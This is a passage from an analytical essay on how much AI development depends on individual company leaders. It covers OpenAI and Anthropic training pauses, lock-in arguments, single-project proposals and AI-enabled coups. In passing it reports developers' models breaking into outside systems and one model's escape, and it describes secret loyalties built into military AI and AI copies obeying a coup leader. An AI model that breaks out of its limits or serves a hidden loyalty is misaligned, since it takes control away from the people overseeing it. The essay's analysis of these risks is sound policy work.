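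The White House accord two weeks later doesn't show how the companies differ either. Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed it alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, which was easy to do because it is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to the industry, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down.

### Anthropic's delay in November

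On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay *pre-training* its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the delay was at least six weeks and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a record-breaking model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

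This was a larger step than either of OpenAI's pauses, but not a complete stop. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

Amodei also asked Congress for a law requiring developers to assess risks before each training run and admit outside evaluators. The law would let a regulator block dangerous models and would limit how quickly AI systems could improve their successors, at first with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

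Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied a few hours later with their own essay. They proposed a limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise in steps as they proved their safeguards worked. A longer Chinese version of the same article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, points out that the main difference between the two companies is that Amodei said who should enforce the rules, while OpenAI left open both the government's role and the penalties.

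That difference could matter a great deal. Someone who forecast only the direction would have been right that both companies would ask for limits, but still wouldn't know whether a company that broke them would face a regulator or only criticism from its rivals.

### Looking for a comparison case

The table shows what happened around the three clearest decisions. The last column shows how much lower the record score would be if the whole industry lost the same amount of time, at a rate of 14 points a year.

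| Decision | Pressure on rivals | What others did | Largest likely effect on the record score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two weeks without some reinforcement learning | Similar, since Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems | Anthropic paused some riskier training in the same summer | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI, September: 11 days | Rivals build similar agents, but this escape was OpenAI's own | Anthropic delayed a training run two months later, for other stated reasons | 0.4 points |
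| Anthropic, November: at least six weeks | The same competition, and no incident | OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry | 1.6 points, some time after January |

None of these effects would be large enough to detect. Epoch AI's trend line reaches about 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 166 to 176 for the next record. The frontier would have to fall more than three months behind the trend before anyone could tell a real slowdown from ordinary variation.

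GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September, doesn't settle the matter either. Epoch AI gives it 167 points, when the line stood at 165. OpenAI might have released a slightly better model, or the same one slightly sooner, if it hadn't paused in August, but a two-week delay is too short to detect in this data.

It is also unclear why the companies acted. Both developers held back briefly after their own models had broken into other people's systems, which suggests that developers react this way regardless of who is in charge. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the two companies hire from the same small group of researchers, so they might have reacted alike because they think alike. Telling these explanations apart would require the same kind of accident at a developer with very different leaders.

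The November delay is better evidence that leaders have a choice, because no accident forced it. In February, Anthropic had given up its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The delay would have surprised a forecaster who had concluded from this that competition left the company no room to slow down.

Still, Anthropic may have had other reasons. It had gone public on 19 November, raising 81.3 billion dollars. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down helps the labs financially, because each new model costs far more than the last and investors want a path to profit. If he is right, a less cautious chief executive might have made the same decision.

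The share price is weak evidence of whether investors liked the delay. It rose by 16 per cent on 30 November, the day of the essay, but on the same day a brokerage recommended the shares and Anthropic joined a major stock index. Nobody can observe how the price would have moved on that news without the essay.

We can't measure how much Amodei mattered to these decisions without an Anthropic that had the same staff, rivals and safety problems but a different person in charge. Jones and Olken could compare dozens of countries before and after a leader's death. We have only three decisions by two companies, neither of which changed its chief executive. The pauses show that a developer can stop for weeks and survive, but not how long it could stop or whether the developer that overtook it would also stop.

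### When a choice might last

So far, one developer's bad decision could be corrected, because rivals were close behind and governments could respond. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this may change. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he answers the objection that the effects of anything we do now will fade given enough time.

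He looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and that predictably make that future better or worse. He calls this *persistent path-dependence* and treats lock-in as a strong form of it. One of his central cases is a dictator who could change course but never will, although only the dictator himself prevents that society from changing.

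Empires and religions have always changed, but MacAskill thinks the main reasons for past change could disappear. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then stays in one slot.

Death limits how long a ruler can hold power, but a ruler who lived indefinitely or left behind exact digital copies of himself would escape that limit. Rulers also can't choose what the next generation will believe. But if most future minds are AI systems, somebody will design their preferences, and a government whose citizens were all designed to want to obey would not need to spy on them.

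An AI could also enforce a constitution. In MacAskill's example, a government trains an AI to understand a set of laws and aim to enforce them, then gives it control of the police and army. The government stores copies of the original AI in several places. Whenever the AI in charge has learned so much that its goals might have shifted, the government reloads the original and uses it to check the AI in charge. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of leaving the job to judges.

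Other kinds of disruption could fade too. Inventions would stop destabilising governments once there was little left to invent. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. If defence became much easier than attack, separate powers could also each keep what they had, including any star systems they had settled.

A ruler wouldn't need all of these from the start. Suppose a world government can hold power for 10 years and uses that time to secure its rule for another 20, then 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The government can't be careless even once during a stage, but if each stage has a 90 per cent chance of success, it has a 59 per cent chance of completing five stages, which cover 310 years, and a 35 per cent chance of completing ten, which cover more than 10,000.

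MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. The one-third figure is an informed guess, which he presents as his own view and doesn't calculate.

His estimate measures how much uncertainty would vanish if we learned everything important that will happen by 2100, including discoveries, wars and accidents. Who gains power is only part of that, so even if the estimate is right, knowing the winner in advance could remove at most a third of the variance in the value of the whole future, and probably a good deal less. For a single outcome, such as the form of government in 2100, it could remove a far larger share.

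A forecaster might also know something about the winner without knowing who it will be. MacAskill argues that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be cruel, manipulative or narcissistic. If so, she shouldn't treat a future world ruler as a randomly chosen citizen.

*The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson's book about an economy of copied human minds, gives a reason to doubt that such control would last. Hanson notes that large software systems get harder to change as people keep adapting them, until it is easier to start again. He expects the copied minds to lose flexibility in much the same way. An AI that has enforced one constitution for centuries may likewise be too rigid to deal with new problems or compete with newer systems.

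Reloading the original AI would keep its goals from drifting, but it wouldn't fix this rigidity. The original would have no information about the intervening centuries, so somebody would have to explain the new world to it, and whoever did so could influence its answers.

The strength of Hanson's objection depends on whether any competitors are left. Internal decay can end a regime, but usually only when a competitor is there to defeat or replace it. A brittle government with strong neighbours would probably lose to them, as the Qing dynasty lost wars to Western powers, but one that ruled the whole world might last a very long time because nobody could replace it.

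### One project or several

If the danger is that nobody can replace the leader, both the number of developers and their character matter. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts to build AGI.

Merging Western companies' AI projects into one would probably reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could also restrain separate companies and competition sometimes pushes them to be safer. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Combining all the computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful near the end of the race. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to slow down later. The effect on security is equally uncertain, since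 a single project would be easier to guard but also a more attractive target for theft.

The effect on power is easier to predict. A single project would have no competitors with the skill to spot its abuses, and no need to sell its best systems to the public. Its leaders would also work more closely with the government. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good for this reason, though it warns against being confident either way.

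Officials could require the project to let many companies sell access to its systems, or limit its right to lobby politicians. But the government could later repeal these rules, since it wrote them for its own project. Competition doesn't have this weakness, because a company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals even if nobody enforces a rule.

Concentrated control also makes a coup easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that someone could use AI to seize power without the many helpers that past coups needed. A head of state could demand AI systems that obey only him, a developer's staff could build a secret loyalty into a system that the army later buys, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself.

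Human helpers are a safeguard because any of them can refuse. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 soldiers and each, independently, has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one AI system replace the soldiers, the copies all make the same decision. With a 1 per cent chance that the system refuses, the plot has a 99 per cent chance of going ahead. The decision depends on how one developer trained the system and who gave the instructions.

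This makes the outcome of a coup depend heavily on particular people, such as a security engineer who checks for hidden loyalties or a general who insists on buying from two suppliers. Requiring every military system to pass tests by several independent teams would make the outcome depend less on any one person.

### Who can restrain a leader

A defender of the original claim can reply that other groups always constrain a developer, since governments can regulate it, investors can withhold money, and customers can go elsewhere. Whoever runs the leading company has to satisfy all of them, which may leave little room for personal views to influence its decisions.

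In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and within five days he was back. The board had the formal power to choose a new leader but couldn't enforce its choice. The staff and investors used their power to keep one particular person, so they evidently didn't think that any competent manager would do. The episode therefore doesn't clearly show that structures are stronger than individuals.

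Governments can prevent AI companies from slowing down together, because a court might treat an agreement between rivals to do so as an illegal cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. Amodei's preferred law would remove that obstacle. If Congress passed it, the speed of AI development would depend less on chief executives and more on who ran the regulator.

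That is a general problem with this reply. A strong state reduces a developer's influence, but the state has its own leaders. In an autocracy, where Jones and Olken found that leaders mattered most, an AI company may have very little freedom because one leader has so much power over it.

The restraints also depend on customers and governments having alternatives. Today a customer who dislikes OpenAI's rules can switch to a rival that already matches OpenAI's current models or will in about three and a half months. A government can threaten one developer because it can buy from another. If a developer got two years ahead in a period of very rapid progress, when the restraints would matter most, its customers and its government might need it more than it needed them, and so have the least power to restrain it.

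### Six effects, sorted

The table gives estimates of how much six social effects depend on who leads. These are judgements based on the evidence so far, and the last column gives the confidence in each one. The estimates assume that several developers remain within about a year of one another.

| Effect | Sensitivity to who leads | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of tasks | Low | Rivals soon offer the same abilities, and many thousands of firms decide whether to use them | High for the direction, low for the date |
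| Distribution of wages | Moderate, and higher for governments than for developers | Taxes and job programmes can change who gains | Medium |
| Misuse | Moderate to high | One careless developer can be enough | Medium |
| Surveillance | Low for developers, high for governments | A government can usually find another supplier | Medium |
| Concentration of political power | High | A few people may decide whether to keep or share control | Medium, because there is no close precedent |
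| Values built into AI systems | High | Developers choose them directly | High for today's systems, low for the distant future |

If one developer got far ahead, the first row would probably change least. Almost any company would want to sell a system that could do office work, because keeping it for internal use would mean giving up a lot of revenue, and investors would question that. The second row could change more, because the company could keep most of the savings.

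A careful leading developer mainly delays misuse. Suppose every leading company refuses to help people break into hospital computers. If a model that anyone can download reaches the same level four months later, criminals can remove its refusals and use it anyway. Four months might be enough for hospitals to repair the flaws that the leading models have found, but it would not be enough to prepare for a new disease if building vaccine factories takes years. The same decision could therefore prevent most of the harm in one case and almost none in the other.

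Better evidence should be easiest to get for surveillance. If two countries buy the same system to analyse camera footage, and only one requires a judge's permission for each search, a researcher can compare how often the police use it in each country. The developer can't explain any difference because it is the same in both. The researcher would still have to allow for crime rates and for how much people trusted the police beforehand.

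Political power belongs near the bottom of the table because neither averaging nor competition is likely to limit how much a few leaders matter once they have won. A forecaster could still predict that powerful people will want to use AI to stay in power, since they have used many other means to do so, but whether they succeed could depend on a court, an election or a handful of engineers.

The most direct example is the values developers give their models. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic has its constitution for Claude. A small team can rewrite a paragraph and change how a system answers millions of people the next month. Customers push the companies towards similar choices, because few will pay for an assistant that is rude or constantly refuses to help. But they push much less on questions that rarely come up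 in ordinary use, such as whether an AI should obey a president who has ignored a court. The companies can differ on those questions for years before anyone outside notices, so a forecaster would have to read the documents and test the models to find the differences.
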